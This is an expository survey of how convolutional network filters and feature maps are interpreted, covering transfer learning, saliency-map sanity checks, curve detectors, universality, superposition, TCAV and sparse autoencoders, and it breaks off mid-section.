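# Interpretability of feature maps in deep convolutional networks and transfer learning

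## Filters, feature maps and pretrained networks

A deep convolutional network is a program that analyses images with thousands of filters, small blocks of numbers that each measure how strongly one pattern is present at every place in a picture. Training sets these numbers automatically. No engineer decides that one filter should respond to stripes and another to wheels, and training doesn't produce a list of what the filters respond to. Interpretability researchers try to identify these patterns and find out whether people can understand them. Their work also matters for transfer learning, in which many users take a network that somebody else has trained on a large collection of photographs and adapt it to X-rays or satellite images, because these users inherit the network's filters.

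### Convolution

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the example below, 0 is black and 9 is white, and the image shows the lower end of a white bar on a black background. The filter beside it responds to vertical edges.

```
image                  filter
0 0 9 9 9 0 0          -1  0  1
0 0 9 9 9 0 0          -1  0  1
0 0 9 9 9 0 0          -1  0  1
0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

Convolution starts by laying the filter over the top-left 3×3 block of pixels, multiplying each of the nine weights by the pixel beneath it, and adding up the products. The left and middle columns of that block are black and the right column is white, so the sum is 9 + 9 + 9 = 27. The filter then moves one pixel to the right and the calculation repeats, until the filter has covered every 3×3 block in the image. The sums form a new grid called the feature map. Most networks then apply ReLU (rectified linear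 unit), which replaces every negative number with zero.

```
feature map              after ReLU
27  27   0 -27 -27       27  27   0   0   0
18  18   0 -18 -18       18  18   0   0   0
 9   9   0  -9  -9        9   9   0   0   0
```

The values are high at the left edge of the bar, where dark changes to light. They are zero inside the bar, because both sides of the filter cover equally bright pixels, and negative at the right edge. After ReLU, the filter responds only to dark-to-light edges, so the network needs another filter with the signs reversed to detect the right edge.

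Each number in the map is an activation. A filter together with its feature map is a unit, which papers also call a channel or a neuron. Even in this small example, different patterns in the picture can produce the same activation. The 9s in the bottom row come from a short piece of a strong edge, but a faint edge with a brightness step of 3 would also give 9 if it ran the full height of the filter.

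### Layers and units

A colour image consists of three grids (red, green and blue), and a filter in the first layer has weights for all three. Filters in the second layer slide over all the first layer's feature maps at once. If the first layer has 64 maps, a 3×3 filter in the second layer has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, and each of its activations combines values from all 64 maps.

Stacking layers enlarges a unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it. With 3×3 filters, an activation in the second layer depends on a 3×3 block of first-layer activations, each of which depends on a 3×3 block of pixels. These overlapping blocks cover 5×5 pixels, so two stacked 3×3 filters have the same receptive field as one 5×5 filter, as *Vehicle Detection in Deep Learning* (2019) illustrates. A third layer extends this to 7×7. Networks also shrink their maps, often by moving a filter two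 positions at a time, which makes receptive fields grow much faster. A unit near the input can therefore respond only to small features such as an edge or a patch of colour, while a unit near the output can respond to a whole wheel or face.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) introduced the ResNet family of networks. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, is still a common choice. It processes a 224×224-pixel image in five stages.

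| Stage of ResNet-50 | Size of each feature map | Convolutional layers | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112×112 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 56×56 | 9 | 1,152 |
| 3 | 28×28 | 12 | 3,072 |
| 4 | 14×14 | 18 | 9,216 |
| 5 | 7×7 | 9 | 9,216 |

The network has 22,720 filters, not counting those on a few shortcut connections that carry maps past a group of layers. About two thirds of the layers use 1×1 filters, which combine values from the maps below at only one position. The last convolutional layer produces 2,048 maps. The network averages each map to a single number, and a final layer turns these averages into a score for each class of image.

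### Pretraining and reuse

The classes usually come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The version that He and colleagues used has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Training starts with random weights. It runs images through the network, compares the scores with the correct labels, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce this error, so the patterns that the filters end up responding to are a by-product.

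A hospital that wants to classify scans doesn't need the 1,000 ImageNet scores, but it may well be able to use the filters. Developers can freeze the filters, replace the final layer and train only the new one. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) does this to detect forged images, training a single linear layer on the 768 or 1,024 numbers that a frozen convolutional network produces. Developers can instead fine-tune the network by continuing to train it on the new images, which changes the filters as well. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) fine-tunes every layer on MRI scans of brain tumours. It is also possible to fine-tune only some of the layers. *CLAIRE-DSA* (2025), which uses X-ray images of stroke patients, fine-tunes only the last three blocks of layers in ResNets pretrained on ImageNet and leaves the earlier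 filters unchanged.

Reusing a pretrained network with its filters frozen is among the oldest demonstrations of transfer learning with deep networks, according to *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (2026). In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), Kornblith, Shlens and Le tested 16 networks on 12 datasets, both with frozen filters and with fine-tuning. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were also more accurate on the new data, with a correlation of 0.99 for frozen filters and 0.96 for fine-tuned ones. But the filters are less general than these correlations suggest. Some common training techniques that slightly raised ImageNet accuracy made the frozen features much worse for reuse, and pretraining hardly helped on two small datasets with finely divided classes.

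Convolutional networks are now used alongside vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute relations between all the patches at once. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) calls transformers the most widely used pretrained vision networks, although a convolutional network did better on the paper's own benchmark. Convolution builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern is the same wherever it occurs. A transformer has to learn both from data. *X-Distill* (2026) says this is why convolutional networks remain popular in medical diagnostics and factory quality control, where labelled images are scarce.

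Recent comparisons partly support this. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that were pretrained without medical images and then fine-tuned on 816,183 chest X-rays. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, outperformed a transformer of similar size on adpatients' X-rays, though often by a point or less, and the two did not differ significantly on children's. The best starting weights came from Meta's *DINOv3* (2025), which pretrains on unlabeled images and trains its ConvNeXt models to imitate a much larger transformer. ConvNeXt also outperformed transformers at detecting changes between satellite images in *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026), even transformers pretrained on satellite data.

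Convolutional networks are sometimes preferable because they run faster. Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, found ResNet-50 and a transformer about equally accurate on endoscopy images (92.12% and 91.70%), but ResNet-50 took 69 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and the transformer took 177. In *An uncertainty-aware framework for data-efficient multi-view animal pose estimation* (2025), however, pretrained transformers beat a ResNet-50 on two of three datasets.

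ImageNet filters are still widely used. *Effects of model architecture and learning strategies on deep learning-based recognition* (2026), a study of microscope images of sewage-treatment sludge, reports that most earlier studies in that specialty started from ImageNet models. Hugging Face's *Model card for mobilenetv3_small_100.lamb_in1k* lists 22,936,709 downloads in one month for a small convolutional network trained on ImageNet. This is only a rough indication of how widely its filters are used, since one person can download the model many times.

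### Ways to look at a unit

The most direct way to examine a unit is to look at its weights. This works for the first layer, where one can display a filter as a small colour image and often see an edge at a certain angle. It quickly gets harder in later layers. A 3×3 filter in the last stage of ResNet-50 has 4,608 weights, which apply to the previous layer's feature maps rather than to colours.

Researchers can overlay a unit's feature map on an image to see where the unit responds. To see what it responds to in general, they run a dataset through the network and collect the images that activate the unit most strongly. Feature visualisation instead synthesises an image by adjusting its pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation.

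### Heat maps and what they leave out

Most users meet feature maps in another form, as a coloured heat map over an image that marks the evidence for the network's answer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the class activation map, which applies to networks that, like ResNet-50, average their last feature maps and feed the averages to one final layer. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the activation of unit $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ for the weight that the final layer gives to unit $k$ in the score for class $c$. The class activation map is then

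$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c \, f_k(x,y)$$

At each position, $M_c$ is the sum of every unit's activation multiplied by that unit's weight for the class. Adding $M_c$ over all positions gives the class score (up to a constant), so the map divides the score among the parts of the image. For the class "barbell" the maps highlight the plates, and for "hen" the head. Zhou and colleagues trained their network on labels alone. By drawing boxes around the highlighted regions, they located objects with an error rate of 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of an older network trained on boxes drawn by people.

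The sum over $k$ also limits what the method can show. Suppose that at some position one unit has activation 3 and weight 2, and another has activation 6 and weight 1. The map shows 12 there, but not that two units contributed or what pattern each responds to. Grad-CAM, a later variant, replaces the final-layer weights with gradients (how much the class score would change if a feature map changed slightly), so it works on many more networks, but it adds up the maps in the same way. Asare and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps for both of their networks fell on polyps 3.6 times as much as expected by chance. A doctor can learn from this that the evidence lay in the right place, but not whether the units were responding to the polyp's texture, its outline or the light reflected from it.

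Some heat maps depend very little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heat maps at each step. Maps that reflect the network's learning should change a great deal, and those from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. Maps from both of these methods stayed almost the same even when no trained weights remained, and they looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no training. They also looked convincing, which is a problem because people had often chosen methods by eye.

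The verdict on particular methods is less firm than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed on purpose-built tasks where the experimenters knew which of two objects decided the label. Passing also doesn't prove that a heat map is faithful, that is, an accurate account of what the network does, because the map could change completely with the weights and still be wrong both times. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the randomisation test and again found gradients and Grad-CAM sensitive to the weights of convolutional networks, but warned that this does not make them faithful.

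### Three senses of "meaningful"

Much of the disagreement about filters comes from different uses of the word "meaningful". A unit whose top-activating images all show wheels is meaningful in the sense that anyone who looks at the images recognises the pattern.

In a stricter sense, a unit is interpretable if a person can predict its response to new images, such as a clock face or a wheel seen from the side. Someone can recognise the pattern in the top-activating images and still predict badly, because those images are a handful out of perhaps a million and do not show what produces a moderate response.

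Knowing what a unit responds to does not show what it contributes to the network's decision. In the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, a unit adds its average activation times its weight to a class score. If the wheel unit's weight for "sports car" is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to that score, even if it responds reliably to wheels. In earlier layers, no single weight determines a unit's contribution, so researchers use ablation, which means switching the unit off and measuring what the network can no longer do. A unit may matter a good deal even if nobody can identify what it responds to.

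There are four competing views on how far filters are meaningful in any of these senses. The first is that many single filters detect things that people can name. The second is that the meaning lies in combinations of filters, so examining single filters would be a mistake. The third is that explaining a network after training is too late, and that designers have to build meaning in during training. The fourth and most sceptical view is that much of what networks use to classify images does not correspond to anything people perceive or have words for.

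## The view that single filters are readable detectors

Researchers who hold this view have examined units one at a time and repeatedly found some that respond to things with ordinary names, such as grass, lamps or curves. They accept that other units can't be described this way, but argue that readable units are common enough to justify studying a network unit by unit.

### Projecting activations back to pixels

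In 2013 researchers had few ways to examine units beyond the first layer. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) traced single activations back to the pixels that caused them. Their eight-layer network closely followed AlexNet, which had set a record on ImageNet the year before.

Their method runs an image through the network, picks one activation and sets all the others in that layer to zero. It then works backwards through three steps.

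1. AlexNet shrinks its maps by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. The method records where each maximum was and now puts the value back there.
2. The method applies ReLU.
3. The layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, spread each value over the maps beneath.

Repeating these steps down to the pixels gives a picture of the parts of the image that contributed to the activation. Zeiler and Fergus made these projections for the nine strongest activations of each unit they displayed. For one unit in layer 5, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background.

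The patterns became more complex from layer to layer. Units in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and many in layer 3 responded to textures such as mesh. Some units in layer 4 responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and some in layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards, in varied poses.

The projections also showed that AlexNet's first-layer filters captured very fine and very coarse detail but little in between, and that its second layer had aliasing, the false patterns that appear when an image is sampled too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus replaced the 11×11 first-layer filters, which moved four pixels at a time, with 7×7 filters that moved two pixels at a time. The share of validation images for which the correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses then fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. Looking at units had led to a better network,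 but the fault concerned image detail, and finding it did not require naming what any unit detects.

A sharp projection is weak evidence by itself. The method discards negative values as it projects back toward the image, as does Guided Backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. The recorded positions also carry some of the original image's layout into the projection. Zeiler and Fergus ran a separate check by sliding a grey square over test images and measuring a unit's activation. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection.

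The same check showed that the part of an image that most strongly activates a unit can differ from the part that most affects the classification. In a photograph of a car, the most active unit in layer 5 responded to text on the car, but covering the wheel lowered the score for the correct class the most.

### Object detectors in a scene network

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, looked for object detectors in a network whose training labels named no objects, where they might be less expected than in a network trained to label dogs, for example. They trained Places-CNN on 2.4 million photographs labelled only with one of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, and compared it with a network of the same design trained on ImageNet.

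"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" first estimates which part of an image each unit responds to. It takes the images that activate the unit most from a collection of 200,000, makes about 5,000 copies of each with a small patch covered in a different place, and records how the activation changes. In the last convolutional layer of Places-CNN, the region that affected a unit's activation was on average 72 pixels wide, although the theoretical receptive field was 195 pixels wide.

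Paid online workers then looked at the 60 image regions that activated each unit most. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that didn't fit, and classified the theme on a six-level scale from simple lines and colours to whole scenes. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of the images. Simple elements were more common in early layers, and objects and scenes in later ones.

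In the last convolutional layer of Places-CNN, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type of lamp. Places-CNN had more object detectors than the ImageNet network, even though only the ImageNet network was trained on labels that name objects.

Zhou and colleagues also asked why these objects appeared and not others. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object occurs in scene photographs, and at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which it is the best clue. This agrees with a separate test, which removed objects from photographs until Places-CNN no longer recognised the scene. In 87% of bedrooms, the bed was among the last things left. This evidence suggests that training produces a detector for an object when the object helps with the task, which would explain why units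 so often match things that people have names for.

The 60% figure applies only to top-activating images and depends on human judgement, which Network Dissection (2017) later replaced with a labelled dataset. Zhou and colleagues could not tell whether the 115 units that didn't detect objects responded to textures or parts, or were not fully trained.

### Features, circuits and universality

A name for a unit does not explain how the network computes it or what later layers do with it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against treating an interpretable unit as a mechanism without evidence of this kind. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked for it in the weights between units. They worked at OpenAI and mainly studied InceptionV1, an ImageNet network from 2014. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

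- **Features.** Networks are built from features that people can understand. A feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer, but often a single unit is enough.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand these too.
- **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

A unit that detects cars is a simple example of a circuit. It has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its receptive field and from wheel detectors in the lower part. In the more elaborate circuit for dog heads, one set of units over several layers responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, with negative weights between the two sets. A later unit combines them and responds to a head facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because a unit that responded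 to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been much simpler.

Olah and colleagues use high-low frequency detectors as evidence that researchers don't only find the detectors they expect. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of these units in the early layers, which respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and smooth areas on the other. Nobody on the team had predicted them, but they make sense as a way to find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background.

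In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", with about 80% coverage of the early layers. Most units were therefore not well understood, and some are polysemantic, such as one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested a single family of units much more thoroughly. They chose curves because they are only modestly more complex than edges, which nearly everyone agrees networks detect. The family consists of ten units in the layer mixed3b. Each responds to curved boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels and prefers a different orientation. Much of the work concerned one unit, 3b:379.

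The images that feature visualisation synthesised for unit 3b:379 showed curves every time, even when the researchers added a term that rewards variety. The procedure adds only what raises the activation, so the unit must respond to the curve itself, even though many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks. The result also makes a second, equally strong trigger unlikely, though it gives little evidence about weaker responses.

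To check the weaker responses, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 photographs from across the unit's activation range by hand, without seeing the activations. Clear curves produced the strongest activations, and curves that were too flat or slightly misaligned produced weaker ones. Straight lines produced activations near zero. Curves rotated more than 45 degrees from the unit's preferred orientation produced the most negative values, which ReLU sets to zero. These results count against the possibility that the unit detects curves at high activations but something else at lower ones.

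However, the match was far from perfect. The unit was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. When the researchers weighted responses by their size, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output. They attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, and closer analysis found faint curves that the labeller had missed in many images. The claim that the unit detects only curves depends partly on that explanation.

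When the researchers rotated an image, one unit's response faded as the next unit's rose, which shows that the units detect the same shape at different angles. The ten units leave some gaps in the range of angles, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find more detectors that fill gaps in the family.

Photographs of curves differ in many other ways, so the researchers drew their own curves and varied one property at a time. Simple drawings raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour made little difference. To test whether the units responded to any shape with the right orientation, the researchers drew sharp angles. These gave weaker responses, which grew as the corner became rounder. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

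**Weights.** The layer below contains simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues looked at the 5×5 grids of weights that connect them to the units in mixed3b. For a unit that detects arches, the pattern looks roughly like this, with + for a positive weight and - for a negative one:

```
from early detectors       from early detectors
of arches                  of upside-down arches
0  +  +  +  0              0  -  -  -  0
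+  0  0  0  +              -  0  0  0  -
+  0  0  0  +              -  0  0  0  -
0  0  0  0  0              0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0              0  0  0  0  0
```

The positive weights form an arch. The unit's activation is high when early detectors respond all along the curve, and curves that bend the opposite way reduce it. Tests with images only cover triggers that somebody thinks to try, but an unsuspected trigger should also be visible in the weights. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one, though they could not explain many small weights. In the next layer, units for circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors, as one would expect if those detectors really signal curves.

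*Curve Circuits* (2021) tested whether its account of how InceptionV1 detects curves left out anything essential. A small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, using only that account. The resulting artificial detectors responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of radii and orientations. The account must therefore contain most of what is needed to detect a drawn curve.

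Together these tests make a strong case that the ten units detect curves. Generalising to the other units that Olah counted as understood is harder, because curves are easy to draw and these units are only a few layers from the pixels. The team also spent months on the family, having expected to spend a week. Cammarata and colleagues reply that the detailed work confirmed what they had seen at first glance, and that synthesised images and photographs are usually enough to identify a unit's main function.

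The researchers also acknowledge that the names given to units become more subjective in deeper layers. One unit in the layer after mixed3b seems to detect upward-facing curves, but puzzlingly it also responds at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so the researchers prefer to call it a detector of tilted 3D circles.

### Whether the same features recur

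The claim of universality matters to people who reuse networks because few hospitals, for example, could spend months studying ten filters. If the same features form in every network, researchers can describe them once, in what Olah and colleagues imagine as a "periodic table of visual features", and a hospital could look up the filters it inherits. Otherwise, each new pretrained network needs its own study, and researchers can learn little about a ResNet-50 from the work on InceptionV1.

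Olah and colleagues called their own evidence for universality anecdotal. They saw curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four networks of different designs, and also found some low-level features in networks trained on scenes.

Others have tested recurrence by running the same images through two networks and correlating the activations of their units. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations of two units at the $i$-th of $N$ positions, with means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ and standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, the correlation is

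$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(b_i-\mu_b)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_b}$$

A correlation of 1 means that two units' activations rise and fall exactly together. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared AlexNet-type networks that differed only in their random starting weights and were almost equally accurate. In the first layer, the best-matched units correlated at close to 1 and the worst at about 0.3. Matches were weakest in the fourth layer. Some units had no single counterpart in the other network. Small groups of units often covered the same range of patterns in both networks but divided it up differently, which favours the view that meaning lies in combinations of units.

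Simple filters seem to recur. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) grouped the filters of networks based on ConvNeXt into eight typical shapes, which simple blurring and differencing can reproduce. A reduced ConvNeXt limited to eight such idealised filters was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one with freely trained filters. But each filter slides over a single map, so its shape alone doesn't reveal what a unit deep in the network responds to.

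*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared more complex units across eight models, including three ResNet-50s, one trained on class labels, one on unlabelled images and one on captions. It counted two units as a match only if each was among the five units most similar to the other. It typically found around 50 shared concepts, such as heads, hands, contours and shading. That is few for networks with thousands of filters, even though several filters can express the same concept. Some searches covered only one class of image, such as a breed of dog, so a broader search might find more.

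Correlation can also overstate how often features recur. Olah and colleagues point out that a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector would correlate strongly because fur and dogs appear together, even though the two units detect different things.

Larger models share more units, but these make up a smaller fraction of the total. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched units between vision models with up to 5 billion weights. The number of shared units grew in proportion to $n^{\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of units in the model and $\alpha$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so the fraction that is shared falls by 60%. Shared units were also more selective in larger models. Dravid and colleagues suggest that the most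 useful features each get their own unit, while each network mixes the other features together in its own way. All their models were transformers, so the trend may not hold for convolutional networks.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks. For each model, they measured how similarly it represents every pair of 22,248 photographs of objects. They reduced these similarities to 50 dimensions, each of which groups certain images together, and did not try to match single units. People looked at the top images for 1,059 of the dimensions. They could find no common theme in 78% of the dimensions that rarely recurred in other models, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. Neither the design of a network nor its training data explained which dimensions recurred.

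This is good evidence that the features networks share tend to be ones people can understand, whether or not they sit in single units. There are exceptions. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) found a volleyball concept in a ResNet-50 that was missing from the smaller ResNet-18, and *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found concepts active only in DINOv2, a vision transformer. Mahner and colleagues found that features that don't recur contribute as much as the shared ones to how a model groups images, so a catalogue of recurring features would miss a large part of what an inherited network computes.

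## The view that meaning lies in combinations of filters

Li and colleagues' comparison of networks suggested that a network may contain understandable features even where no single unit represents any of them. Researchers who take this view look for features in directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's units. They treat an interpretable unit as a special case, a direction in which one weight is large and the others are close to zero.

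### Random directions and rotated axes

An early experiment cast doubt on readable units. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single units with random combinations of units. For unit $i$, the top-activating image in a collection $I$ is

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in I} \; \phi(x)\cdot e_i$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations for image $x$, and $e_i$ is a list with 1 in place $i$ and 0 everywhere else, so their product is the activation of unit $i$. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a list of random numbers, $v$. If three units have activations of 2, 5 and 1, the product with $e_2$ is 5, and the product with the random direction $v = (0.5, -0.1, 0.8)$ is 1 - 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3.

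Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that produced the highest values for single units with those that did so for random directions in activation space, using a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet. The images for random directions had themes as clear as those for single units. If almost any direction produces top images with a clear theme, such a theme is poor evidence that training has turned a particular unit into a detector. But they judged the themes by eye, from a few images for each direction.

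Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, repeated the comparison with a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. They took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and rotated the axes of its 256 units. A rotation replaces the units with an equal number of mixtures at right angles to one another. With two units and a rotation of 45 degrees, the new activations are

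$$r_1 = 0.71\,u_1 + 0.71\,u_2, \qquad r_2 = -0.71\,u_1 + 0.71\,u_2$$

The rotation loses no information, because reversing it recovers $u_1$ and $u_2$, and a network that includes this reverse step gives exactly the same answers as before. Yet the 256 new axes matched 80% fewer different concepts than the original units did, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. If all directions were equally interpretable, the new axes should have matched about as many concepts as the original units.

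*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, adds a test in which the team retrained the upper layers. Accuracy was 51.7% on the rotated activations and 51.9% on the original ones, so the network can do its task about equally well without nameable units. The team had already tested batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's activations during training. It seemed to reduce the number of nameable detectors considerably, although accuracy rose slightly.

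The longer account also helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues reached a different conclusion. A random direction can look like a detector to someone who sees only its strongest responses. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a random direction looked highly consistent, but over the whole dataset the direction matched the concept less well than the best single unit did.

The two results are compatible. Readable top images are weak evidence that a unit represents a concept, but units do match concepts far more often than random directions do. One likely reason is that ReLU acts on each unit separately, so training tends to align features with individual units. Neither experiment, however, compared units with directions chosen to match a concept.

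Fong and Vedaldi compared single units with combinations of units in *Net2Vec* (2018). For each concept, they learned one weight per unit so that the weighted sum of the feature maps marked the concept's pixels. These combinations generally matched concepts better than the best single unit did. Most concepts needed several units, and many units contributed to several concepts. This supports the view that meaning lies in combinations of filters, but the combinations had an advantage because they were fitted to the concept labels and the single units were not. A fitted combination may also pick out a concept that the network's later layers do not use.

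### Polysemantic units and superposition

Polysemantic units are the other main reason for looking beyond single units. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a unit late in a convolutional network whose synthesised images blended a yellow dog with a bathtub wherever the optimisation started.

A possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two units could represent three features this way.

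| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 1 |
| Grass | 1 | 1 |

The top-activating images of unit 1 would show stripes and grass, and those of unit 2 would show wheels and grass. Both units look muddled, yet the next layer can separate the features:

$$\text{stripes} = \text{ReLU}(u_1 - u_2)$$
$$\text{wheel} = \text{ReLU}(u_2 - u_1)$$
$$\text{grass} = \text{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 - 1)$$

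When only grass is present, both units are at 1 and the three results are correctly 0, 0 and 1. The scheme fails when stripes and a wheel appear at the same position, because both units are again at 1 and the next layer wrongly registers grass.

How much this matters depends on how often the features occur. If each is present at 1% of positions, independently of the others, stripes and a wheel coincide at only one position in 10,000, so the network can detect a third feature with only rare mistakes. If each were present half the time, stripes and a wheel would coincide at a quarter of all positions, and the scheme would be useless. Superposition therefore works only for sparse features, those that are absent most of the time. Many visual features are sparse. For example, most places in most photographs contain no wheel.

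In larger layers, random directions are closer to right angles. Two random directions in a layer of $n$ units typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where 0 is a right angle. For the 2,048 maps at the end of ResNet-50, this is about 0.02, so very many features could share the layer with little interference between any two.

Directions also have a weakness, because direction alone doesn't determine what the next layer detects. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling a layer's activations can switch later units on or off. In the example above, unusually strong stripes give activations of 2 and 0, so the grass formula produces 2 + 0 - 1 = 1. Faint grass, with activations of 0.5 and 0.5, gives 0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.

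### Finding a direction from labelled examples

Researchers who have a concept in mind can use labelled images to look for its direction. The best-known method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. To study stripes, a user collects striped images and random ones, runs them through the network and records one layer's activations. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images.

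The next step is to find out whether moving the activations slightly in this direction would raise the score of a class, such as zebra. If $h_k$ is the score for class $k$ as a function of the layer's activations, the sensitivity for image $x$ is

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(\phi(x)) \cdot v_C$$

In a layer with two units, suppose the gradient is (0.3, -0.1) and $v_C$ is (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity is then 0.24 - 0.06 = 0.18, which is positive, so moving the activations slightly in the stripes direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images with a positive sensitivity.

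A linear classifier can separate almost any two small sets of images in a layer with hundreds of units, so finding a separating direction proves little. Users therefore repeat the procedure with random images instead of the striped ones and check that the real concept gives a clearly different score.

TCAV can find only concepts that somebody has thought of and collected images for. Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TraNCE*, add that the choice of example images strongly affects the explanation. For instance, if the striped images all show animals, the direction may partly represent fur.

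### Factorising feature maps

Matrix factorisation looks for directions without being given any concepts. A user runs images of one class through the network and arranges the activations in a table $A$, with one row for each position in each image and one column for each unit. The method then approximates $A$ as the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \lVert A - UW \rVert^2$$

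Each row of $W$ is a direction, and the matching column of $U$ gives its strength at every position, which the user can display as a heat map. For 100 images in the last stage of ResNet-50, $A$ has 4,900 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 10 million numbers. With 20 directions, $U$ and $W$ together have about 139,000. Since no entry of $U$ or $W$ is negative, the directions can only add to one another, which tends to make them look like parts of an image.

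CRAFT and ICE both use this method on convolutional networks. CRAFT applies it to crops from images of one class, then varies the strength of each direction to estimate how much that direction affects the class score. ACE, an older method, clusters similar image regions instead. Akpudo and colleagues say it loses information when it discards outliers.

Users normally ask for far fewer directions than there are units, so factorisation summarises a layer but can't undo superposition. In the example with three features, two directions are enough to reproduce the table exactly. Factorisation would find stripes and wheels and describe grass as stripes plus a wheel.

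Akpudo and colleagues also object that factorisation starts from random numbers and so gives different directions on every run. They doubt that linear combinations can capture the differences between very similar classes, such as breeds of dog, and replace the factorisation with a non-linear autoencoder. They report better results than earlier methods on such classes. They also argue that researchers shouldn't judge a set of concepts only by how well it reproduces the network's predictions, because a set may reproduce them well and still be inconsistent.

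### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary with more directions than the layer has units, so it can in principle recover features in superposition. For a list of activations $x$ at one position, it computes the strength $f_i$ of every feature and then rebuilds $x$ from the feature directions $d_i$:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

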